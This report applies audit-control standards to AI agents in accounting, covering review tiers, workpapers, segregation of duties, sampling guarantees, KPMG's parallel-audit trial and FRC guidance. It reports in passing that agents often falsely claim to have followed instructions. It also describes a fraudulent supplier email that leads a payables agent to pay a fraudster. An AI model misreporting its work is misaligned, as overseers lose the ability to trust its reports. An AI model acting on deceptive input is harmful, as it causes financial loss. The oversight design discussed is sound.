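The PCAOB's rules for work by another audit firm may fit agents better than its rules for the firm's own staff. A lead auditor can't assume that another firm shares its habits, so AS 1201 requires the lead auditor to put more in writing. The lead auditor states the scope, the risks and the size of error that matters. The other firm describes the tests it plans, and the lead auditor decides whether they need changing. If the other firm needs closer supervision, the lead auditor may have to choose the tests itself. Afterward, the lead auditor reviews specified documents and a written statement from the other firm on whether it followed the instructions.

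Most of these controls work with an agent, and asking for a plan before the work starts takes little effort. The exception is the written statement that instructions were followed, because agents often claim this when it isn't true, whereas a firm that signs a false statement risks its reputation and perhaps its license. When one outside firm supervises another, AS 1201 also requires the lead auditor to evaluate that supervision. Similarly, someone who supervises an orchestrator should review how it checked the other agents' work as well as the combined result.

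### Tiers of review

In a typical audit, a junior prepares the work, a senior reviews it, a manager reviews it again, and the partner concentrates on the hardest judgments. This order follows the principle, described in ISA 220, that more experienced people review the work of less experienced ones. Under AS 1201, the partner must still personally review enough of the file to determine, among other things, that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the conclusions.

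Using an agent upsets the usual order, in which more experienced staff review the work of less experienced staff. If a junior runs the agent, she becomes the first reviewer of its draft, which may cover matters she has never handled. It makes little sense to compare her experience with the agent's. The first reviewer needs to be able to recognize a mistake, so it should be someone who could have prepared the work herself. That person may be a senior, whose time costs more.

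Reviewers at higher tiers also depend on the people or agents below them to identify difficult items. The PCAOB requires supervisors to direct their staff to report significant issues, and it makes every team member responsible for raising concerns. Suppose ten of a month's 1,000 items are difficult, and the partner looks only at what the team refers to her. She misses one if the staff refer nine of the ten, but six if an agent refers only four, and she can't tell from those four that any are missing. A company can reduce this risk by having software refer items above a certain amount and having someone check a random sample of what the agent didn't refer.

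The tiers can't all be agents, because agents built on the same model may share blind spots.

The auditing standard ISA 220 separates the work a partner may assign to others from the work she must do herself. IAASB's *First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022) explains that she may assign work the standard says she "shall take responsibility for", but must do it herself if the standard says only that she "shall" do it. For example, she may have seniors review the juniors' work, but she must determine for herself that the amount of review was right. A company could divide the duties of an agent's supervisor in the same way, letting her assign the tracing of sources but requiring her to decide how many items to check.

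Before dating the audit report, the partner also has to "stand back", in the guide's words, and determine whether she was sufficiently involved. This control carries over unchanged because it concerns the reviewer's involvement, regardless of who or what prepared the work. A controller who started forty agents on Monday and approved everything on Friday might have to conclude that she wasn't involved enough.

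### Workpapers that an outsider could follow

AS 1215 requires an audit file that an experienced auditor new to the job can follow. According to the PCAOB, this test comes from the US government's auditing standards. The file must also "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed". Initials beside each step of the audit plan don't show this on their own, so the team should keep documents that support them. ISA 220 notes that ISA 230, the international documentation standard, requires the partner to record when she reviewed the work and how much of it she reviewed.

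These rules rely on false records being hard to make. A junior who fakes a test of 40 invoices has to make up 40 plausible invoice numbers and amounts, so faking it saves her little work, and anyone who checks the real invoices will catch her. An agent can write a convincing record in seconds, so the evidence that it did the work has to come from the software's logs. Good logs can make the file more complete than a person's, though thousands of lines of log would fail the outsider test too. The PCAOB wants documents organized to give "a clear link to the significant findings or issues", and an agent's file needs to link each conclusion to the log entries behind it.

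Some of the more detailed rules in AS 1215 suit agents well. An auditor who tests documents has to record which ones she tested, for instance by noting that she started with invoice 452 and took every 40th after it. "I checked a sample of invoices" wouldn't be enough. If a company requires the same detail from an agent, a script can compare the documents the agent says it checked with the log of its actions.

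Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final conclusion. An agent may leave this out unless someone asks for it, so the brief should require a list of anything that contradicts the agent's conclusion. Once the team has completed the file, nobody may delete anything from it, and any addition must show its date, author and reason. This rule matters more when an agent can rewrite an entire workpaper in a minute.

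The PCAOB doesn't accept an auditor's spoken explanation as enough evidence that a test took place if the file doesn't show it. An agent's explanation, given afterward, of why it approved an invoice deserves even less weight. A person at least has a memory of the decision, however unreliable, while the agent generates new text that may have little connection with what produced the approval.

### A second reviewer outside the team

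Audits under PCAOB rules also need a review by someone who didn't take part in them. PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires this reviewer to be independent of the client and competent enough to have led the audit. Unless the firm is exempt, she can't have led either of the two previous audits. She evaluates the team's significant judgments, including how it dealt with risks she identified herself. The firm can't let the client use the audit report until she approves.

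The evidence that engagement quality reviews work is modest. In *Engagement Quality Review*, PCAOB staff found some signs of better audits and very small increases in hours after the standard took effect, but they couldn't show that the standard caused the improvement. Firms also often do these reviews badly. *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (O'Bannon, 2023) reports that 42% of the firms inspected in 2022 drew criticism over their reviews, up from 37% in 2020. According to PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023), the failings included reviewers without the necessary competence, missing approvals, and audits with no review at all.

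When the preparer is an agent and the second reviewer is a person, the control carries over almost unchanged. Companies can enforce part of it better, because software can block a payment or a report until the reviewer approves it. The two-audit gap presumably exists because someone who used to lead the audit would be judging her own earlier decisions. Whoever wrote the agent's procedure would also be judging her own decisions, so she shouldn't be the independent reviewer.

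A second agent is a poor substitute for an independent human reviewer. A person's independence depends mostly on their interests and past involvement. A reviewing agent has no financial interest in the client or personal ties to the team, but it may run on the same model as the agent that prepared the work.

Under PCAOB rules, the second reviewer also should not make decisions for the team, and the same rule suits AI reviewers. A reviewer who corrects the work becomes one of its preparers, and then nobody outside the team has reviewed the correction.

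### Segregation of duties in a payables department

Segregation of duties means splitting a transaction among several people so that no one person can both make and hide an error or fraud. The client operates this control, and the auditor tests whether it works. To pay a company's suppliers, its payables department has to create a record for each supplier, enter invoices, approve them, pay them and reconcile the payments to the bank statement. An employee who could do all five steps could invent a supplier, pay herself and hide the theft in the reconciliation. If different people do these steps, she needs an accomplice and risks exposure by looking for one.

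Someone can deceive an agent or give it bad instructions, even though it has no financial motive of its own. Suppose a fraudster poses as a packaging supplier and emails an invoice for $8,400, with a note that the firm has a new name and bank account. An agent that handles all five steps adds the new supplier, enters the invoice, finds an open order for the same amount, approves the invoice and pays it. At the end of the month, it compares the payment on the bank statement with its own entry in the ledger. The two agree, so the reconciliation doesn't reveal the fraud.

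KPMG warns that agent workflows risk "collapsing traditionally separate roles into a single orchestrated process". The department's chart may still show five roles, each assigned to an agent, while one orchestrator directs them all. KPMG adds that a shared model makes the risk worse, because one flaw can affect every agent at once. If a clerk and a manager would each believe one fake email in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. Two agents with the same model, reading the same email, might let through nearly one in ten. The second agent may not check the first agent's work at all, since that may fall outside its task.

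Separate agents with separate permissions are still worth having. An agent that enters invoices but can't create suppliers has no way to act on the fake email, however convincing it is. Separate permissions limit what each agent can do, but the agents are still likely to accept the same false information. People are therefore most useful where new information enters the process and where money leaves it. One possible arrangement follows.

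| Step | What an agent does | What a person or ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Create supplier | Drafts the record | A purchasing employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had, then activates the record |
| Enter invoice | Enters it and compares it with the order and the delivery record | Software rejects duplicates and amounts that don't match |
| Approve | Collects the evidence | The manager whose budget is paying approves it |
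| Pay | Prepares the batch of payments | Software accepts only active suppliers and approved invoices, and a finance employee releases the batch |
| Reconcile | A separate agent with read-only access matches payments to a statement that comes straight from the bank | A controller who neither approved nor released the payments reviews the result |

The fake email now fails at the first step, when the employee calls the real supplier and learns that its name and bank account haven't changed. The arrangement still needs four people, but they spend much less time typing and matching.

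Agents may also help companies that are too small to separate duties. If a bookkeeper does everything and the owner has no time to check, the owner could have a read-only agent reconcile the bookkeeper's payments. This adds some separation of duties, provided the bookkeeper can't change the agent's instructions or choose which statements it receives.

### Separating those who configure from those who approve

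KPMG suggests that companies ask who can create, deploy or modify agents, and who approves and monitors that authority. Companies also have good reason to go further and prevent the people who configure an agent from approving its results.

Whoever writes an agent's instructions influences every transaction it handles. A dishonest employee could add a line saying invoices under $2,000 from a certain supplier need no purchase order. If she also approves the agent's work, she can accept each of those invoices, and the log will show an agent following its instructions and an approver doing her job. An honest employee who misunderstood the rule for credit notes when she wrote the instructions will probably think the agent's wrong entries are right.

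The person who configures an agent knows its weaknesses and can spot them sooner, which is the argument against separating configuration from approval. She can still review the agent's work and correct the procedure, as long as someone else gives the final approval. In a small company, where one person has to own the agent and approve its output, a colleague could instead approve changes to the agent's instructions, since there will be far fewer of these than invoices.

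### What can a sample show?

Auditors often test a sample of transactions and draw a conclusion about the rest. Sampling carries over well to agents' work because the arithmetic depends on how the reviewer chose the items, not on who or what prepared them.

Let p be the share of items that are wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen items contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of a batch is wrong, 59 random items will all be correct only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). So if a reviewer checks 59 random items and finds no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that the batch's error rate is below 5%. To say with the same confidence that it is below 1%, she needs to check 299 items and find no errors.

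| To show that the error rate is below | Random items needed, with no errors | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

A sample of 59 invoices supports the same conclusion about a batch of 5,000 as about one of 500,000, which makes sampling attractive for agents that handle a lot of work. The conclusion holds only if the invoices are chosen at random, so checking the 59 easiest to find or the first 59 of the month isn't enough.

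If the reviewer finds one error in the 59, she can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 8%. A plan that allows one error from the start needs 93 items to show a rate below 5%. If she plans for 59 and extends the sample to 93 if she finds an error, a batch with a 5% error rate will pass about 7.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

The arithmetic also assumes that she recognizes every error she sees. If she misses one in five, a true error rate of 5% looks like 4%, and she needs 74 clean items instead of 59.

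A sample is poor at finding rare errors. If one invoice in a thousand is wrong, the chance that 59 items include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999⁵⁹ = about 6%.

In a batch of 10,000 invoices, there would be about ten such errors, and the reviewer would usually see none. Missing them may be acceptable if each costs $20, but not if one is a $90,000 payment to a fraudster, so it makes sense to check every large item and sample the rest. The PCAOB's documentation rules mention both approaches and give "all checks over $10,000" as an example of a complete selection.

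### Why the result expires

A sample describes the batch it came from. Applying the result to next month's work assumes that the same process will handle the same kinds of cases. A new model or a changed instruction breaks this assumption. Staff change too, but usually one at a time, while a model update can affect every invoice from the next morning on.

The mix of cases can change even if nobody touches the agent. Take the agent that gets 1% of domestic invoices wrong and 20% of foreign ones. When 5% of its invoices are foreign, its overall error rate is

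0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = about 2%.

If the company starts buying more abroad and the share of foreign invoices rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 6.7%. The claim that the error rate is below 5% is then no longer true, even though the agent hasn't changed. A company should therefore take a new sample after any change to the model or the instructions and whenever the mix of work shifts noticeably. Sampling domestic and foreign invoices separately would also have shown the difference in error rates earlier.

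### Releasing some answers without review

A batch with too many errors overall may still contain a group of answers that are safe to use without reading them. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, November 2026) gives a method for finding that group with a statistical guarantee.

The workflow in the study uses two models. A generator answers a question, and a verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The generator then tries again. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. If no answer reaches that score within those rounds, the task goes to a human expert.

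To choose a rule, a company runs the workflow on pilot tasks, picking one of the possible pass scores at random for each. Whenever an answer passes, an expert marks it right or wrong. For each rule, the company counts the checked answers that the rule would have released (R) and the errors among them (B). It then works out how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the company's limit, α:

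p-value = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B).

With no errors, this is (1 − α)ᴿ, the formula that gives the 59 invoices. A low value is evidence that the rule is safe. But when a company tests many rules, a bad one may pass by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. In Cho and Sun's study, which compared 30 rules, 88 clean answers were enough to guarantee approval for a rule that used all ten rounds. Testing one rule at the same confidence level would have taken 45. From the approved rules, the method picks the one that releases the most work. If it approves none, people handle everything.

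The study's method guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, that the chosen rule's true error rate among released answers would be no more than 5%. A company can set both numbers. The guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores are unreliable, because the experts' judgments show how good the released answers are.

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. After ten rounds, 88.65% of the answers to the questions available for calibration were right, so releasing all of them would have broken the 5% limit.

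| How the workflow released answers | Share released | Errors among those released |
|---|---|---|
| The method, after 1,000 expert checks | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| The method, after 5,000 expert checks | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The figures for the method are averages over 30 repetitions. With 1,000 checks, it released nothing in 27 of the 30. With 5,000, it almost always chose a rule that allowed ten rounds but required a perfect score. That rule was probably safe already, but with 1,000 checks the company wouldn't have had the evidence to approve it. On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the method approved no rule under the 5% limit, even after 800 checks.

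The company would have to make 5,000 checks before it could skip a quarter of future ones, and would then have to process about 20,700 more tasks to save as many checks as it had made. The method would save work overall much sooner if experts would have reviewed the pilot tasks anyway. Cho and Sun also prove that any method would need most of this effort when the workflow's error rate is close to the limit. In a simulation, a workflow with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed 600 checks, while one with a rate one point below it needed 16,300. Improving the agent can therefore save expert time even if it releases no more answers than before.

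Like the results of an ordinary sample, the guarantee holds only while the tasks are independent and come from the same mix as the pilot, and neither model changes. It also treats every error as equally bad and assumes the experts' judgments are correct. In the study, those judgments came from a benchmark's automatic grader, which the researchers had revised and checked with AI help, rather than from working accountants. The workflow only answered questions. A company whose agents make payments would need a separate limit on the size of any one mistake.

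### Inspecting finished files

Some checks happen long after the work is finished. Under AS 1215, audit firms keep their files for seven years, and inspectors from inside and outside the firm may read them to judge the quality of the work. Under ISA 220, partners consider whether the findings from their firm's monitoring affect their own audits.

Inspection finds recurring faults, and it presumably makes people more careful because they know someone may check their files. An agent won't work more carefully for that reason, but the person who approves its work might, so inspectors should look at what that person checked as well as what the agent did.

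Finding recurring faults may work better with agents than with people. Suppose an inspector discovers that an agent entered credit notes as invoices. The company can correct the procedure once, search the logs for every credit note the agent handled, and have someone fix the entries. With ten clerks, it would have to find out which of them had misunderstood and retrain them. An inspector may also want to rerun the old case to see what went wrong, but if the vendor has withdrawn the model, the rerun will only show what its replacement does.

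Inspections also need to happen sooner. An agent that enters 5,000 invoices a month will have entered 30,000 by an inspection six months later. Inspecting a few files each month would limit how many entries need correcting.

### Which controls carry over

| Control | Does it carry over? | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision where errors would do more harm | Unchanged | Nothing |
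| More supervision for less able preparers | With changes | Use measured error rates for each task and model instead of experience |
| Preparer's statement that it followed instructions | Fails | Compare the work with the log |
| Tiers of human review | With changes | The first reviewer must be able to do the work, and software refers large items |
| Tiers of agents that share a model | Fails | Put a person in at least one tier |
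| Workpapers an outsider could follow | With changes | Other software records what the agent did |
| Human reviewer outside the team | Unchanged | Treat the people who configured the agent as part of the team |
| Segregation of duties among people and agents | With changes | Separate permissions, keep people at supplier creation and payment, and separate configuring from approving |
| Segregation of duties among agents that share a model | Fails as a check on judgment | Separate permissions still limit what each agent can do |
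| Random sample of a finished batch | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Using a past sample to trust future work | With changes | Sample again when the model, the instructions or the mix of cases changes |
| Later inspection to find recurring faults | With changes | Inspect sooner, and keep the logs and version numbers |
| Later inspection to make the preparer careful | Fails | It may still make the human reviewer careful |

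## What happened when audit firms put agents to work?

Audit firms have begun using agents in their audits. In 2026, KPMG's UK firm had more than 100 agents examine the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London, while its accountants audited the same accounts in the usual way. According to a Financial Times report on the trial, carried by The Irish Times, auditors had used AI for particular tasks before, but not across every phase of a large UK audit.

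### Project Exponential

KPMG called the trial Project Exponential. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff built the agents in four months and ran them. KPMG won't give the exact size of the team.

Staff set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the company's business and previous audits. The agents gathered and analyzed data, documented their work and drafted conclusions. They worked with one another autonomously and could suggest next steps. Staff periodically checked the work and challenged the conclusions, and an audit partner then signed off the experimental audit. KPMG didn't rely on the experiment for its real opinion on the accounts.

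Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, a person had to step in because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG didn't explain in its public account how the failure was found. The agent may have stopped and asked for help, which would mean a control point worked, but if a reviewer just happened to notice, similar failures elsewhere may have been missed.

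All of these results come from KPMG, which hopes to sell AI-based audits. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that the firm didn't answer a request for more detail before publication. The public account doesn't give the number of problems each team found, the number of the agents' questions that led to a correction, or the hours each audit took. The agents also started with information from earlier audits, so some of their depth may come from what human auditors had already learned about the company.

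Burnet said the system gives "full visibility and full traceability" by recording, with timestamps, the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters. Such a log can show that an agent opened a document, but not whether the agent understood it.

### What a parallel audit can measure

Running two audits side by side is expensive, but it can give an estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) the accountants find 20 real problems, the agents find 25, and 15 are on both lists. The agents found 15 of the accountants' 20, or 75%. If they are equally good at finding everything else, their 25 are about 75% of all the problems, so the total is about

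20 × 25 / 15 = 33.

Together the two teams found 30 different problems, which leaves about three that neither found.

The estimate assumes that the two teams miss problems independently. If both tend to overlook the same problems, which is likely when the agents work from the accountants' old files, the true total is higher than the estimate. Someone also has to confirm that every problem on each list is real. Even so, these three numbers would be much more informative about the agents than the claim that they asked better questions.

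KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits, which would be a better test than one company. But Burnet said few companies have data clean enough for agents to work with. If KPMG chooses only from those few, the results may not apply to the rest of its clients. She also said the technology wasn't yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that some companies may not want it.

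PwC has also run several "parallel audit" projects. Andy Hammond, its global assurance leader, said these projects test AI extensively without relying on it. The Irish Times gives no results from them.

It is also unclear who would benefit from any savings. KPMG acknowledged "clear time-saving opportunities" but declined to say whether its fees would fall. KPMG International, the global organization the UK firm belongs to, has negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor by arguing that AI will make the work cheaper.

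### Agents on live audits

Firms appear to use agents more narrowly on audits they rely on. In a US press release, KPMG (2025) announced agents for Clara, the platform its auditors use around the world. The agents help vouch expenses (check recorded expenses against documents), search for debts the audited company hasn't recorded, and test costs it has incurred but not yet been billed for. KPMG said that over the following year it would add agents for testing controls and analyzing financial statements.

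These are sensible jobs to start with because each has a limited scope and a document to check the answer against. But the release is only a product announcement with no error rates, and it dates from April 2025, so it is a poor guide to what the agents can do now.

KPMG has since begun centralizing control of its agents. According to IT Brief UK, the firm is adopting Microsoft Agent 365 across its global organization to manage how it deploys, monitors, updates and controls them. A firm with agents in many countries needs a system like this to keep an inventory of them.

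A wider survey suggests that most auditors use AI for less demanding work. In the August survey, by the research firm Gartner and cited by ITPro, 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way, but only 30% used it for audit testing or writing audit scripts. Research, brainstorming risks and drafting reports were more common uses. The respondents probably ran audit departments inside companies, so the figures may not describe the large accounting firms.

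Benchmark results are another reason for caution. Even the best model failed most of Surge AI's handbook tasks, though auditors would supervise an agent more closely than that test allowed. A firm that wants to rely on an agent's work needs a way to establish how good it is, and the FRC has tried to describe one.

### Three ways an audit tool can do harm

The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) calls it a world first for audit regulators. The guidance explains how existing auditing standards apply and, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, creates no new ones. *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026) says the FRC was not responding to bad audits it had found.

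The FRC divides the risks to an audit into three kinds. The most obvious is that the tool's output is deficient. A model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself. Output can also be deficient when every component works as intended, because information may lose some meaning each time it passes between components.

People can also misuse good output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarizes any leases it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a complete summary of the contracts and never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts. The tool worked as intended, so testing it would not have prevented the error.

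Finally, the firm's audit method may not meet the standards, even if the tool works and staff follow instructions. This can easily happen when a tool reads every contract instead of a sample, because the tool may establish less about each contract than an auditor would by testing it. If so, a method that treats the tool's reading as equal to an auditor's test overstates what the audit has shown.

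### Four precautions that can substitute for one another

To reduce the risk of deficient output, the FRC suggests careful design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review and oversight. It lets each firm decide how much confidence it needs in the output and then how much of each precaution to use, so more of one can justify less of another.

If 10% of a tool's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 1% of outputs are still wrong after review. If a better-designed tool is wrong only 2% of the time, reviewers need to catch only half the errors to get the same result. This assumes that a better tool doesn't make reviewers careless, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt that.

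The FRC also accepts that it may be right to use a tool that makes more mistakes if the audit as a whole is better for it. Suppose a client has 2,000 contracts, and ten of them contain a serious revenue error. An auditor who tests 60 at random will include 0.3 of the ten on average. A tool that reads all 2,000 and misses a fifth of the bad ones will flag eight for her to test. The tool will also flag some contracts with nothing wrong, and auditors usually choose samples by risk, which works better than random selection. Even so, the example is a reasonable argument for judging a tool against the procedure it replaces instead of against perfection.

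This flexibility makes the guidance hard to enforce. It leaves every important quantity to professional judgment, including the acceptable number of errors, the amount of testing and the extent of review. Two firms could use the same tool with very different safeguards and both say they had followed the guidance.

### How does a firm certify a tool?

Certification is how a firm establishes that a tool works as intended before audit teams rely on it. The FRC's guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. Approval to summarize board minutes is little evidence that the same model can assess revenue contracts. A firm can define a use broadly to avoid repeating the process, but it then needs more testing to get the same assurance.

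The process can examine what goes into the tool, how its parts fit together and what comes out. Firms usually can't see a language model's training data, and vendors may not explain how their components work. The FRC doesn't think this rules a tool out, but the firm may have to test the outputs more. These are harder to test than a calculator's, because many are judgments or summaries with no single right answer. The FRC suggests scoring them against structured criteria to make graders more consistent.

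A firm's tolerance for errors depends on how the output will be used. The hypothetical firm in the FRC's examples certifies its board-minutes tool without requiring perfect accuracy because auditors must also read the minutes. It would have tolerated fewer errors if auditors didn't have to read them.

A firm may recertify a tool after a material update, performance problems, or a change in the relevant standards or policies. It may also do so because it wants to use the tool for something materially different or because enough time has passed. The guidance lets the firm decide how long to wait, and recommends monitoring the tool's failures in the meantime.

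Before full certification, a firm can release a tool to a few teams for feedback. The FRC notes that these teams often carry out the ordinary procedures in full as well. Project Exponential applied the same precaution to a whole audit. The ordinary procedures protect the client from the tool's mistakes, but the firm saves no work until it trusts the tool enough to drop them.

### From a contract to the audit file

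The FRC's second example is a tool that picks out the riskier contracts for revenue testing. Accounting rules determine when a company may count a sale as revenue, and contracts with unusual terms are more likely to produce mistakes.

The tool first divides each contract into numbered passages, as the board-minutes tool does. A language model then extracts content that may indicate risk. Some indicators are unambiguous, such as the word "refund" or a contract longer than a set limit. Others need judgment, such as whether the company should account for a software license and a support service as separate promises. The model assesses these in a later step, with a different prompt for each indicator. Ordinary software then adds up a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

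Suppose a software contract has a refund clause, a five-year term, and a license that is hard to separate from the support. If the firm gives these indicators 2, 1 and 3 points (an invented scale), the contract scores 6. With a threshold of 4, an auditor tests it. But if the model overlooks the support clause, the score falls to 3 and nobody tests the contract. A threshold of 2 would still catch it, but auditors would also have to test more harmless contracts.

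The hypothetical firm identifies four ways the selection could go wrong and takes precautions against each.

| What could go wrong | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the wrong content | Prompt writers consult audit and accounting specialists |
| The model misses relevant content or extracts irrelevant content | The tool cites numbered passages, and the firm tests it on contracts with different wording and from different industries |
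| The model misjudges what it extracted | The tool can look up technical guidance, and it refers doubtful cases to the auditor |
| The weights or the threshold are wrong | Specialists help set them, and the certification team checks the scores for real and hypothetical combinations of indicators |

The firm also has to prevent misuse of the tool. Auditors can see which indicators led to a contract's selection, so they can choose tests that address those risks. Training explains the tests and warns staff that they are still partly responsible for the contracts the tool didn't select. The main risk to the audit method is that the firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts and so does too little other work on revenue.

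The team records in the audit file that it used the tool, why the tool suited this client, which contracts it selected, which indicators those contracts showed, and what the tests found. The firm keeps the rest of the tool's documentation centrally, so an outsider would need both sets of records to follow the work.

Nobody checks the tool's verdict on each contract, so the firm depends heavily on the tool's test results. Auditors are supposed to watch for signs of wider problems while they test the selected contracts. This may reveal that the tool selects harmless contracts, but it is a weak way to find the risky ones it missed, because those aren't among the contracts being tested. Testing a small random sample of the unselected contracts would measure the problem directly. The FRC's example doesn't include such a sample, though it allows for other work on revenue.

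### Who answers for the result?

Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* quotes Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, as saying, "You can't blame it on the box." In the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), he says that firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorized to sign audit reports, are accountable for audit quality. Under the PCAOB's rules, the partner in charge is likewise responsible.

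Babington added in The Irish Times that auditors must be able to explain how they used the technology, challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence. This is hard when a hundred agents have worked on one audit. A partner can examine how her team used a tool on a client's audit, but she probably can't tell whether the firm tested the tool well before certifying it. She has to rely on the firm, and if it certified a faulty tool, every audit that uses the tool may contain the same fault.

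This makes the firm's central processes more important to supervise. The FRC is already moving its main focus to them, according to City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision*. City AM doesn't describe the change as a response to AI, but the new focus would work well for supervising agents, since examining one certification process could reveal a problem that affects hundreds of audits.

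ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) describes new guidance from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which lists opacity, autonomy, scalability and speed among the features that can make ethical decisions harder. It advises accountants to consider how tools interact as well as assessing each one alone. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* notes that a joint committee of Britain's accountancy bodies issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI in June 2026.

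### When a useful finding threatens independence

An agent that reads all of a client's records will come across things that have nothing to do with the audit. Suppose it notices that the client paid some packaging invoices twice and could save money by switching suppliers. The double payments suggest a weakness in the client's controls, which an auditor should report. Recommending another supplier is closer to consulting, and auditors face restrictions on giving audit clients that kind of advice.

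The FRC published guidance on this problem on November 16, 2026. It covers telling a client's managers or directors about such findings and giving them access to the technology so they can produce their own (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The risk is greater when the work behind a finding isn't part of the audit.

Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats to auditor independence. A management threat arises if the auditor in effect helps run the company. A self-review threat arises if the auditor may later have to audit the results of its own advice. A self-interest threat arises if the auditor seems to be trying to win future work by demonstrating technology the client lacks. A familiarity threat arises if the auditor regularly offers findings on unrelated subjects, which may make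 it look too close to management.

The guidance adds no new requirements and doesn't ban sharing. When an auditing standard requires auditors to report something, such as a significant weakness in controls, doing so doesn't threaten their independence. Auditors also don't have to document a formal assessment of every finding. But firms can be tempted to overhype AI to sell additional services, and Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, describes the guidance as a warning against this.

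The risk could grow as agents improve. A human team rarely has time to look for savings on packaging, but an agent that already has the invoices can do it cheaply. A firm can reduce the temptation by setting the agent's brief and access so that it works only on questions that serve the audit. The client would lose some useful information, but could still get it from an adviser who doesn't audit its accounts.

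### Has anyone outside the firms checked?

Audit committee chairs, who appoint and oversee a company's auditors, have reason to want independent evidence. The Irish Times cites an October 2026 report by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a policy and research group for large audit firms, in which 23% of chairs had "limited" confidence in AI. They worried about data security, invented information, and auditors becoming less skeptical by relying too much on AI. The other 77% weren't necessarily confident, and the figure covers AI in general, not agents specifically. People often approve an agent's requests without much thought, so the worry about skepticism is well founded.

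KPMG gave the FRC a high-level overview of Project Exponential, which is much less thorough than an inspection. An ordinary inspection of that client's audit would presumably examine the conventional work, because KPMG relied on that work for its opinion.

The FRC's guidance on AI reports no inspection findings about agents' work. According to DataSnipper, which sells audit software, McConnon of the FRC explained that inspectors had seen little early generative AI in audit procedures because inspections run about a year behind the audits and firms mostly used it for general productivity. The FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026 and share the findings with the wider market. Given the delay in inspections, it may be 2027 before inspectors examine audits that relied on agents in 2026.
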